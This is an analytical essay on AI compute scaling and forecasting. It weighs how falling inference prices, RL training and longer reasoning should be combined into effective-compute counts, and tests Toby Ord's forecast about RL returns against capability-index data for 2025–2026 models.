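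The fast initial fall may partly reflect a premium that companies charge while they have few competitors, so it doesn't show that the cost of computation fell as quickly. Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing* also points out that the headline comparison uses the price of answering one multiple-choice question. Long agentic tasks, which concern Ord most, could get cheaper at a different rate.

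In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) measured prices across the whole market instead of only the cheapest model at each level. He estimated each model's capability from its benchmark scores, then calculated how list prices per token changed at constant capability. From January 2025 to July 2026, these prices fell about 40% per year, with a 95% interval of 10% to 59%. They fell in a few steps when new models appeared, and didn't fall at all between January and July 2026.

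Price per token misses the saving when newer models use fewer tokens, so Zhu also tried to measure the price per completed task. Zhu reported a result in the first version of the paper but withdrew it in the November 2026 version. One method shows prices rising from April 2025, another shows them rising faster from September 2025, and a third shows them falling from March 2026, but none of these changes is statistically distinguishable from zero. The token counts come from a single measurement in the summer of 2026, so they can't show how token use changed before then. They also cover only 14 of the 87 models on Epoch AI's cost frontier, so they can't refute Epoch AI's 13-fold figure.

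The break-even calculation depends heavily on how fast the price falls. If people ask the same number of questions every year and the price keeps falling at a constant rate, the total cost of all future answers is finite. The last column gives that total in months of spending at today's price.

| Estimate | Annual fall in price | All future spending, in months at today's price |
|---|---|---|
| Zhu, per token | 1.7-fold | 24 |
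| Epoch AI and Gundlach and colleagues, low end | 5-fold | 7.5 |
| Epoch AI and Gundlach and colleagues, high end | 10-fold | 5.2 |
| Roodman | 13-fold | 4.7 |

In the earlier example, extra inference cost $200,000 a day at first. With prices falling tenfold per year, all the extra inference the model would ever need costs about $32 million. That is more than the $9 million that extra RL costs when RL is small, but far less than the $900 million it costs once RL has reached parity. Falling prices therefore greatly weaken the case for later increases in RL, but have little effect on the case for the first ones.

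The extra cost of longer reasoning lasts longer if use grows. If the number of questions grows as fast as the price falls, spending never declines and the extra cost continues as Ord says. Extra training can also cause part of the fall in price, by producing models that reason more briefly or examples for smaller models to imitate. A developer deciding whether to pay for training should compare its cost with what inference would cost without it, which outsiders can't observe from market prices.

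## How should a count of effective compute add the three kinds?

Forecasters combine several kinds of progress into one number called effective compute, which is physical training compute multiplied by the efficiency gain from better methods. The gains add on a logarithmic scale, so a tenfold increase in training compute and a tenfold efficiency gain total two orders of magnitude.

RL and inference don't fit easily into this sum. Suppose a developer increases pretraining tenfold and RL a thousandfold, with RL starting at 0.1% of the original pretraining compute. Total training compute grows from 1.001 units to 11, or 1.04 orders of magnitude, so the RL increase hardly counts. Adding the orders of magnitude of the two increases gives 4. Inference isn't part of the training total. A useful count needs weights that reflect how much each kind of compute improves the model.

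### A count from before reasoning models

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known count in *From GPT-4 to AGI*, the opening chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He estimated that physical compute grew 3,000 to 10,000 times between GPT-2 and GPT-4, or about 3.5 to 4 orders of magnitude, and that better algorithms added 1 to 2 more. For the four years after GPT-4, he expected another 3 to 6 orders of magnitude in total, with a best guess of about 5. He concluded that models could plausibly do the work of an AI researcher by 2027.

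That total leaves out RL and longer reasoning. Aschenbrenner put them under "unhobbling", his word for removing obstacles that keep a model from using abilities it already has. He found it hard to put such gains on the same scale as the rest, but he did give some equivalents. In one experiment, human raters liked a small model trained on human preferences as much as a model over 100 times larger without that training. He also estimated that chain-of-thought prompting was equivalent to more than ten times the compute on mathematics and reasoning.

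He also considered what would happen if models could reason productively for millions of tokens instead of hundreds. Using the exchange rate from Jones's board-game experiments, he valued those four orders of magnitude of inference compute at very roughly three of pretraining compute. Including them would have raised his best guess from 5 orders of magnitude to 8, but he left inference out of his count.

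### Compute-equivalent gains

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) put such improvements on one scale in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. They take a model trained with compute C, apply an enhancement, and ask how much training compute, C′, a model without the enhancement would need to reach the same score. The compute-equivalent gain is C′ / C.

The team ran no experiments and calculated most gains as lower bounds from published results. For example, a model with 6.7 billion parameters that had learned to use tools beat GPT-3 on several tests. GPT-3 used about 20 times as much training compute, so the gain on those tests was at least 20-fold. The table gives some of their estimates.

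| Enhancement | Compute-equivalent gain | One-off cost, as a share of training compute | Inference cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the model to reason step by step | over 9 on many benchmarks | none | 10x |
| Choosing among 100 answers with a trained checker | over 26 in mathematics | 0.05% | 200x |
| Learning to use tools | over 20 on facts, mathematics and dates | 0.1% | unchanged |
| Training on cleaned technical text | about 5 in science and engineering, over 67 in mathematics | 10% | unchanged |
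| Training on instructions and human preferences | over 3,900 in following instructions, none on many language benchmarks | 0.31% | unchanged |

The last row includes an early form of RL, in which the model learns from human preferences instead of checked answers. Its benefit counts as a gain and its compute as a one-time use. On one kind of test, this training helped as much as increasing compute by at least 3.6 orders of magnitude. On many others it had no benefit, so no single figure for it could go into a count of general progress.

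The top two rows allow a rough check on Ord's rates, by which 1,000 times more inference matches 100 times more pretraining. At those rates, each order of magnitude of inference matches about 0.67 orders of magnitude of pretraining. On the same measure, step-by-step reasoning gives at least 0.95 (log₁₀ 9 for a tenfold increase in inference), and the checker gives at least 0.61. Ord's figure lies between the two, but both are lower bounds from models of 2023 or earlier.

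Davidson and colleagues didn't estimate how much several enhancements would be worth together. Two tenfold gains might combine into a hundredfold gain, or into little more than a tenfold one if both fix the same mistakes. *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements*, a later attempt to extrapolate these gains, calls for experiments on how they combine. It also acknowledges that its forecasts rely on an ill-defined "average task".

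### Efficiency estimates and benchmark trends

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) focuses on training, so it has no separate term for longer reasoning. RL compute belongs in the training total, but developers publish too little about it for outsiders to work out a trend. Existing estimates of the efficiency gain therefore don't fully capture improvements in RL. For pretraining, these estimates range from 1.1-fold to 300-fold per year. The essay estimates the gain for all training, including RL, at about tenfold per year, with an 80% interval from twofold to 50-fold.

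Forecasters also have to decide how much effective compute a future ability will require. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report estimated this from the compute it would take to train something like a human brain, and two later models used the same method. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) instead extrapolates METR's measurements of the length of coding tasks that AI agents can complete. It defines effective compute as the training compute that today's methods would need to match the capability of the best AI at a given date.

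The group doesn't have to choose weights for RL and inference, because their effects are already in the trend. If agents complete longer tasks because they reason for longer, the extra ability looks like higher effective compute, even if training compute and methods haven't changed. This works as long as the mixture behind the trend keeps growing in the same way. If RL has been growing unusually fast from a small base, a forecaster who extrapolates the trend without assuming slower growth is treating a temporary boost as permanent.

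Safety rules based on effective compute depend on the same choices. A developer's safety framework might require new tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute. A thousandfold increase in RL, from 0.01% of pretraining to 10%, adds only 10% to training compute, so a count of physical compute wouldn't trigger the tests. By Ord's rates, the same increase is worth as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining, which would trigger them. Users can also increase inference after the developer has finished testing. Davidson and colleagues suggest a safety buffer, with protective measures starting below the level of capability considered dangerous, to leave room for later enhancements.

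### A worked example

Suppose that, over some period, pretraining compute grows by 1 order of magnitude, RL by 3 and inference by 1.5. These inputs are invented. Let the weights be the number of orders of magnitude of pretraining that match one order of magnitude of each kind. The count is then

total = 1 × w(pretraining) + 3 × w(RL) + 1.5 × w(inference)

Pretraining has a weight of 1 by definition. Ord's rates give 1/3 for RL and 2/3 for inference. The table compares these weights with a plain sum and two other sets.

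| Method | Pretraining | RL | Inference | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 1 | 3 | 1.5 | 5.5 |
| Ord's rates | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3.0 |
| Ord's rates with RL's slope doubled | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4.0 |
| Jones's rate for inference, with RL worth half as much | 1 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 3.6 |

The plain sum makes the period equivalent to about 300,000 times more pretraining, while Ord's rates make it equivalent to 1,000 times more. If effective compute usually grows by one order of magnitude a year, as Aschenbrenner expected, the two counts differ by two and a half years of progress.

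The plain sum is almost certainly too high, because it assumes that ten times more compute of any kind gives the same gain. Choosing between 3.0 and 4.0 is much harder, because the evidence for a doubled RL slope comes from experiments much smaller than OpenAI's. Epoch AI adds in a footnote to its reply to Ord that the returns on inference may also be higher than his figures, since he mostly doesn't count gains from choosing the best of several attempts.

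All four totals also assume that the gains are independent. In Shen and colleagues' chess experiments, more pretraining made the RL curve steeper, and a simple weighted sum does not account for that. The weights in such a sum, if measured on one model, may therefore be too low for its successor, even if the RL method has not improved.

### Counting the same gain twice

RL often makes a model reason for longer, and a careless count includes that extra reasoning under both RL and inference. In the example, inference grows by 1.5 orders of magnitude, or about 30-fold. Ord's comparison on hard mathematics found a similar increase, with Claude Sonnet 3.7's chains of thought roughly 30 times as long as its predecessor's answers. If RL caused all of the increase, and the RL weight came from a curve along which reasoning grew by the same amount, the 1.0 for RL already includes the benefit of longer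 reasoning, so the correct total is 2.0, not 3.0.

To avoid counting the same gain twice, a forecaster can measure RL's gain at a fixed reasoning length and add inference separately. Alternatively, the forecaster can include the longer reasoning that RL causes in RL's gain, and add inference only for increases beyond that. Ord's weights contain an unknown amount of overlap between RL and inference, because OpenAI didn't publish the inference setting for its training curves.

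A forecaster can also count a better RL recipe twice. Doubling RL's slope adds 1.0 to the example's total. If the period is one year, the forecaster might add another 1.0 for better methods, based on Epoch AI's guess of tenfold per year, and arrive at 5.0. But that guess covers all of training, including improvements in RL, so it already includes some or all of the 1.0 from the steeper slope. Adding both is reasonable only if the estimate of better methods covers pretraining alone.

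Steeper slopes cause a further problem because the efficiency gain grows with compute. If a new RL recipe has twice the slope of the old one, a tenfold increase in RL compute achieves what would have taken a hundredfold increase before, so the new recipe is ten times as efficient. After a thousandfold increase, the same recipe is 1,000 times as efficient.

Researchers have measured this effect in pretraining. In an experiment that Epoch AI cites, the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an older type of network at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. Physical compute grew 30-fold between those points, but effective compute, measured in terms of the older network, grew about 120-fold. The extra factor of four came from running the same algorithm on more compute. Someone who saw only the results might credit it to new inventions, and so expect algorithms to keep improving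 even if compute stopped growing.

Better data also complicates the count. The essay argues that improved training data accounts for much of what researchers have called algorithmic progress. If a developer buys better problems for RL and trains on them for longer, the gain depends on both changes. An estimate of better methods and a slope for RL compute might each include the full gain, so adding them could count it twice.

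### Gains that don't repeat or don't transfer

RL's growth in the example is affordable only if RL starts at a small fraction of pretraining's cost. If it starts at 0.1%, it reaches 10% after the increases in the example. Another thousandfold increase in RL would then raise the total cost of training about 92-fold. Yet by Ord's rates, each thousandfold increase in RL adds the same 1.0 to the count.

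With the same weights, RL adds 1.0 to the annual count at the pace between o1 and o3, a tenfold increase every four months. Once RL can grow only as fast as a budget that quadruples each year, it adds 0.2. In a February 2026 comment, in a thread with Tremlett and other readers, Ord guessed that RL had about one tenfold increase left before it matched pretraining. He thought developers could afford one more after that, since GPT-4.5 had already used ten times more pretraining compute. The two increases together would add about 0.7.

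Ord's RL weight also comes mostly from competition mathematics. If the task were recalling obscure facts, RL and longer reasoning might both contribute almost nothing, so the total in the example would be close to 1.0.

A forecaster could keep a separate count for each kind of task. That would be less convenient than a single count, but a forecast of when AI will automate software engineering doesn't need a weight that also works for medicine. The more a forecast depends on general ability, the more weight it should give to pretraining, at least until someone measures how widely the gains from RL spread.

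Inference causes a different kind of error, because the extra compute is needed again every time someone uses the model. An increase of 1.5 orders of magnitude multiplies the compute for each question by about 32. A company with a fixed number of processors could then answer only about a thirty-second as many questions, even though its model is better by this count.

Whether this matters depends on the forecast. Davidson and colleagues note that the cost of using a model once is usually tiny next to that of training it, so it hardly affects when someone can first demonstrate an ability. The cost of use matters much more for a milestone such as the AI Futures Model's Automated Coder, an AI that replaces the entire coding staff of a company trying to build general AI. A model that can do any one coding task at 32 times the usual cost might still be too expensive to do all of them. Forecasters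 can avoid confusing these cases by counting training and inference separately, or by stating how cheaply the AI must work to meet the milestone.

### Do poor returns mean longer timelines?

In the October 2025 summary of his RL essay, Ord says that poor returns on RL and slower growth in pretraining leave less progress to come from compute than people might have thought, which lengthens timelines. He later predicted that the boost AI progress has received from more compute since 2020 will roughly halve. When a reader asked whether it would halve again with each generation, he said he was describing how much less important scaling would be, and that its pace at any particular date was hard to predict. He expected a small slowdown in 2026 and an appreciable one from 2027, though he said a new way of using compute might take over.

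The size of the delay depends on what else drives progress. If compute and algorithms each add half an order of magnitude per year, as in Aschenbrenner's count, five orders of magnitude take five years. If compute's contribution halves, they take 6.7 years. If algorithms also improve half as fast, perhaps because researchers need more compute to find better ones or benefit from them, they take ten years.

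But poor returns shouldn't lengthen every forecast. Someone who gave each tenfold increase in RL the same weight as one in pretraining has overestimated progress and should expect milestones later. The AI Futures Project extrapolates from measured abilities, which already reflect the actual returns. For that kind of forecast, the important question is whether RL and inference compute will grow more slowly than they did while METR collected its data. The project allows for slower growth in compute and other inputs, and in most of its simulations better software provides most of the progress towards general AI.

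The treatment of compute is only one source of uncertainty in the group's forecasts. In its December 2025 model, the group moved the median date for fully automated coding from 2027 or 2028 to 2032, mostly because it had changed its estimate of how much AI would speed up AI research before then. That shift is larger than the two-and-a-half-year difference between the plain sum and Ord's rates.

### What could make up for the slowdown

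Better methods could replace some of the progress that compute no longer provides, but only if they improve faster than before. If methods improve tenfold per year, as Epoch AI's author guesses, they add 1.0 to the annual count, more than the 0.8 lost when RL's contribution falls from 1.0 to 0.2. But a forecast that already includes this 1.0 can't count it again to offset the loss. Some of the past gains from methods may also have depended on the same growth in compute.

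Longer reasoning may also become less necessary. According to Epoch AI's reply to Ord, the amount of reasoning that models can do in a single pass through the network seems to be growing exponentially. Tasks that once required a long chain of thought might then need far fewer tokens. Epoch AI adds that RL doesn't seem to drive this trend. It also notes that the trend may require larger models, which use more compute per token.

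The reply also says that developers have put much of their effort since o3 into applying RL to new domains, not just scaling it up in mathematics and coding. Scaling up RL can still take little compute in a domain where developers have used little of it. Suppose RL on mathematics already uses as much compute as pretraining, while RL on some other skill uses 0.1% as much. Increasing RL on the other skill tenfold would add less than 1% of the compute used in pretraining. A developer could do the same for 20 such skills with less than a fifth of pretraining compute.

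Extending RL to new domains seems the strongest reason to expect that gains from RL will continue to take little compute for a while, but each new domain needs a way to score answers. Training on more domains also makes a model better at more things without necessarily raising its best performance. That might be enough to automate many ordinary jobs, but a forecast of superhuman research would depend more on whether skills learned in one domain transfer to others.

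Some people argue against Ord that a few extremely valuable tasks can justify very high inference costs. In the discussion thread, Ben West asked him about charts showing OpenAI's compute and revenue both tripling each year, which might mean the value of better models grows as fast as their cost. West also questioned the assumption that a task twice as long is worth only twice as much. Under that assumption, a model that needed eight times the compute for each doubling in task length would soon cost more than its work was worth. But solving a research problem that nobody else can solve might be worth far more than the researcher's wages.

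Ord doubted that OpenAI's charts show compute causing revenue. Revenue that grows in proportion to compute implies a power law with an exponent of 1, while the exponent relating compute to pretraining loss is about 0.05. He thought it more likely that revenue determines how much compute the company can buy, or that the company sets prices to cover its investment. His objection to the charts is persuasive, but more compute could still be enormously valuable in a few tasks. Those tasks matter most to timelines if they include AI research, because even an AI researcher that is expensive to run could speed up the search for better and cheaper methods.

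Ruiloba Portilla notes that for a given amount of training compute, more inference eventually stops improving results, even with an unlimited budget. Past that point, no finite weight in a count can express the exchange rate between training and inference. A forecast about tasks that no current model can do therefore depends on how much additional training moves that limit, which Ord's rates can't provide.

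## Does observed progress show which exchange rates are right?

In an October 2025 essay on RL scaling, Ord made a forecast that we can check against later models. He thought that increasing RL compute another tenfold might give developers one more jump in reasoning ability beyond GPT-5, which OpenAI had released that August. RL would then cost at least as much as pretraining, so each further tenfold increase would multiply the total cost of training. Ord called this "the end of the line for cheap RL-scaling" and concluded that longer inference was the only form of compute scaling left.

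If he is right, RL compute should soon grow no faster than companies' training budgets, and further gains should come mostly from better methods or from using more tokens. It would count against him if a developer increased RL compute a hundredfold beyond GPT-5's at little extra cost, or if a single tenfold increase produced several such jumps. A big gain from larger pretraining runs would contradict his broader conclusion but not his RL forecast. Continued progress alone doesn't refute him, because the forecast is only about how much it costs to improve models with more RL compute.

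### The index has not slowed

Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many benchmarks into a single scale. It fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so one point is a twentieth of the gap between those two models.

| Model | Release | Index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 137.6 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 147.1 |
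| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155.1 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 166 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | by November 2026 | 173.4 |

Epoch AI fitted a line through the models that had the highest index score when they came out, using data from 1 September 2026. That line has risen 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. An earlier analysis of the same index dated the speed-up to April 2024 and put the rate since then at about 15 points a year. If April is right, the speed-up began five months before o1-preview, so RL for reasoning can't explain all of it.

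Lee reports the score for GPT-6 Astra in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, and it lies almost exactly on the line. The blogger thezvi reports the score of 173.4 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*. That score is about 5 points above the line and close to the top of the line's 90% range for mid-November (about 164 to 174). Small differences mean little, because Epoch AI recalculates the scores as results come in. For example, Claude Opus 5 had 159 in an early report and 161.6 in the September data.

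In a later comment, Ord expected a small slowdown in 2026, but the index doesn't show one. The best score rose 12 points between December 2024 and December 2025. It then rose another 11 points by September 2026 and 18 by November.

The gap between o1 and o3 gives an estimate of the size of Ord's "one more jump". OpenAI used about ten times as much RL compute for o3 as for o1, and o3 scored 4.4 points higher. Adding 4.4 points to GPT-5's score gives 154.4, a level GPT-5.2 Pro passed two months after Ord's essay. Fable 5.2 is 23 points above GPT-5. At 4.4 points per tenfold increase, that gain would take about 200,000 times GPT-5's RL compute. This is far beyond any company's budget if GPT-5's RL compute was anywhere near its pretraining compute. So either RL now gives much more per tenfold increase than it did for o3, or most of the progress since GPT-5 came from something else.

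### GPT-5 did better with less training compute

Capability can rise a lot even when training compute falls. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), OpenAI probably trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, which came out five months earlier. Yet GPT-5 scores 12 points higher, which is about two years of progress at the older rate.

Epoch AI's explanation is that developers had been spending about 100 times more on pretraining than on later training, and that new reasoning methods then let them get the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pretraining. In its example, a model with $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of later training using the new methods matches one trained without them that had $200 million of pretraining and the same $2 million of later training. OpenAI could have applied these methods to GPT-4.5, but it didn't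 have time to run the extra experiments and fix the training problems while competitors were catching up.

The comparison covers only the final training runs. OpenAI's projected spending on research compute, including experiments, grew from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, so developing GPT-5 probably took more compute in total. Epoch AI also asks whether a small model's compute count should include the compute for a larger model that wrote some of its training data.

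GPT-4.5 had about ten times GPT-4's pretraining compute and performed at least as well as that increase would predict, so it was not a failure of pretraining. The prediction comes from Tmychow's blog post, *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, which estimates the effect of pretraining from eight Llama 3 models. Meta released them within eight months, so methods had little time to improve between them.

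The index gives a similar result. Llama 3.1 scores 115.4 with 8 billion parameters and 129.0 with 405 billion. If both models were trained on the same amount of text, the larger one used about 50 times the compute, and each tenfold increase added 8 points. At that rate, ten times GPT-4's compute would raise its score to 134. GPT-4.5 scored 137.6, and two years of better methods could easily account for the difference.

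GPT-4.5 seems to have disappointed specifically in coding. In *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer that he believes OpenAI found it worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model. GPT-4.5 is still 3 points ahead of that model on the overall index.

None of this shows how much RL is worth relative to pretraining. Epoch AI says that tripling the compute for later training was at least as useful as tripling pretraining compute. By Ord's rates, tripling RL compute is worth only as much as multiplying pretraining compute by 1.4. Comparing GPT-5 with GPT-4.5 doesn't show which claim is right, because GPT-5 also reasons at much greater length when answering.

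Comparing the index gains doesn't help much either. The index rose 4.4 points from o1 to o3, about half the 8 points that the Llama models gained per tenfold increase in pretraining compute, whereas Ord's rates imply a third. But the Llama gain per tenfold increase falls from 11 points between the 8 and 70 billion parameter models to 5 points between the 70 and 405 billion ones. Depending on which Llama models one uses, ten times more RL is worth anywhere from 40% to 95% of ten times more pretraining. This range also assumes that only RL compute improved between o1 and o3.

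### Different exchange rates fit the same line

Suppose the index rises by a fixed number of points for each tenfold increase in each kind of compute. Its yearly gain is then

gain = (P × p) + (R × r) + (I × i) + m

where P, R and I are the yearly growth in pretraining, RL and inference compute, in orders of magnitude, and p, r and i are the points that each order of magnitude adds. The last term, m, covers better methods and data. Only the gain on the left is public for the leading companies. The table shows two invented sets of values that both produce 14 points a year.

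| Cause | Yearly growth, in orders of magnitude | Points each adds, if RL is weak | Yearly gain | Points each adds, if RL is strong | Yearly gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 0.5 | 8 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| RL | 1 | 2 | 2 | 8 | 8 |
| Inference | 0.5 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Methods and data | – | – | 6 | – | 2 |
| Total | | | 14 | | 14 |

A tenfold increase in RL compute is worth half as much as a tenfold increase in inference compute in the first case and twice as much in the second. If RL compute stopped growing, progress would slow to 12 points a year in the first case and 6 in the second. We couldn't tell which case is right from more years of steady growth. We would need a period in which one kind of compute grew faster or slower than before while the others kept their pace.

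Growth in RL compute may have slowed from tenfold every four months to about fourfold a year, as Epoch AI forecast. At 4.4 points per tenfold increase, that would cut RL's contribution from 13 points a year to less than 3. The index kept rising at least as fast as before, so if growth in RL compute did slow, either each tenfold increase added more points or other causes made up about 10 points a year. Alternatively, RL compute may have started from a lower level than outsiders thought and kept growing quickly.

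There seems to be no public estimate of pretraining or RL compute for the closed frontier models of 2026, so all of these explanations remain possible. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* attributes the model to "big bets across pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment", but doesn't give the contribution of each. Epoch AI had predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5, but this has not been confirmed either.

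Research may also be speeding up. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi cites METR's estimate that AI makes research and development at Anthropic about 1.9 times as fast. Better methods could then arrive sooner even if the returns on compute stayed the same.

An overall score can also hide a slowdown in one field. Lee gives GPT-6 Astra 170 for mathematics and 164 for software engineering, and gives Claude Fable 5.1 167 for software engineering. If RL stopped helping in mathematics while developers extended it to new subjects, the overall index might keep rising at the same rate.

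A high score also doesn't guarantee equally good work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), Hong tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, including the two that top its index. This is compatible with Ord's suspicion that RL improves benchmark scores more than it improves other skills, but the gap could have other causes.

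### Successive models at equal token budgets

Comparing an old and a new model at the same number of tokens would remove the effect of longer reasoning. The 2026 results closest to this comparison show new models doing as well or better with fewer tokens. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on GDPval v2, a test of professional projects, while using 22% fewer output tokens.

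The gain would probably be larger at equal length. If scores rise 10 points per tenfold increase in tokens, using 22% fewer tokens lowers the score by about 1 point, so the gain at equal length would be about 7 points. In coding, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra tied with Claude Fable 5.1 at about 60% of the cost per task, mainly because Astra used fewer tokens than any other agent in the ranking.

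Longer reasoning can't explain these results, which counts against the idea that it is the only remaining way to improve models. However, the results don't show how much RL, pretraining, data and better methods each contributed. OpenAI also designed GDPval v2 and ran the test itself. And a larger model can use more compute even if it writes fewer tokens.

On other tests, more spending does seem to be the main cause. Claude's score on AutomationBench rose from 42.5% to 51.4% with Fable 5.2, and thezvi attributes the gain essentially to spending more.

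### One model at several reasoning settings

Testing the same model at different settings isolates the effect of inference compute. On the general index from Artificial Analysis, Fable 5.2 scores 62 at its "high" setting and 65 at "max". This 3-point difference is more than half the 5-point gap between GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra in Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Someone who compared a new model at "max" with an old one at "high" could therefore greatly overestimate the gain from training.

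Some of the rise in Epoch AI's trend line may also come from heavier inference. Five of the 13 reasoning models on it are OpenAI's "Pro" versions, which use more compute on each question. The Pro version scored less than half a point above the standard one for o3 and GPT-5, about 2 points above for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, and 3 points above for GPT-5.5. So heavier inference could account for about a quarter of the 11.7-point rise from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 Pro. The scores have error ranges of several points, and OpenAI doesn't say how much more compute the Pro versions use, so we can't use these gaps to calculate how much a given increase in inference compute raises the score.

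More effort doesn't always help. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* reports Vals.ai's tests on Vibe Code Bench, a set of programming tasks. Claude Opus 5 scored 76.7% at its lowest effort setting, 82% at medium and 89.8% at high, but only 88.3% and 88.4% at the two settings above that. Vals.ai found that the highest settings tend to produce more complicated programs with more errors. Comparing models only at maximum effort on this test would slightly understate Opus 5's ability and greatly overstate its cost.

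### One base model at several RL budgets

Researchers have trained the same small chess or mathematics base model with different amounts of RL and compared the results, but no company has published such a comparison at equal token budgets for a 2026 frontier model.

The index contains two older pairs that come fairly close. DeepSeek-V3 scores 133.1, and DeepSeek-R1, built on the same base, scores 139.7. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B from July 2025 scores 139.0 in its ordinary version and 144.8 in its reasoning version. Both reasoning models also write much longer answers, so the gains of 6.6 and 5.7 points combine the effects of RL and inference. Each pair also has only two levels of training, so even if answer length were held fixed, it would show only what a first round of reasoning training adds. Ord's forecast depends on what the next tenfold increase adds after several have already taken place.
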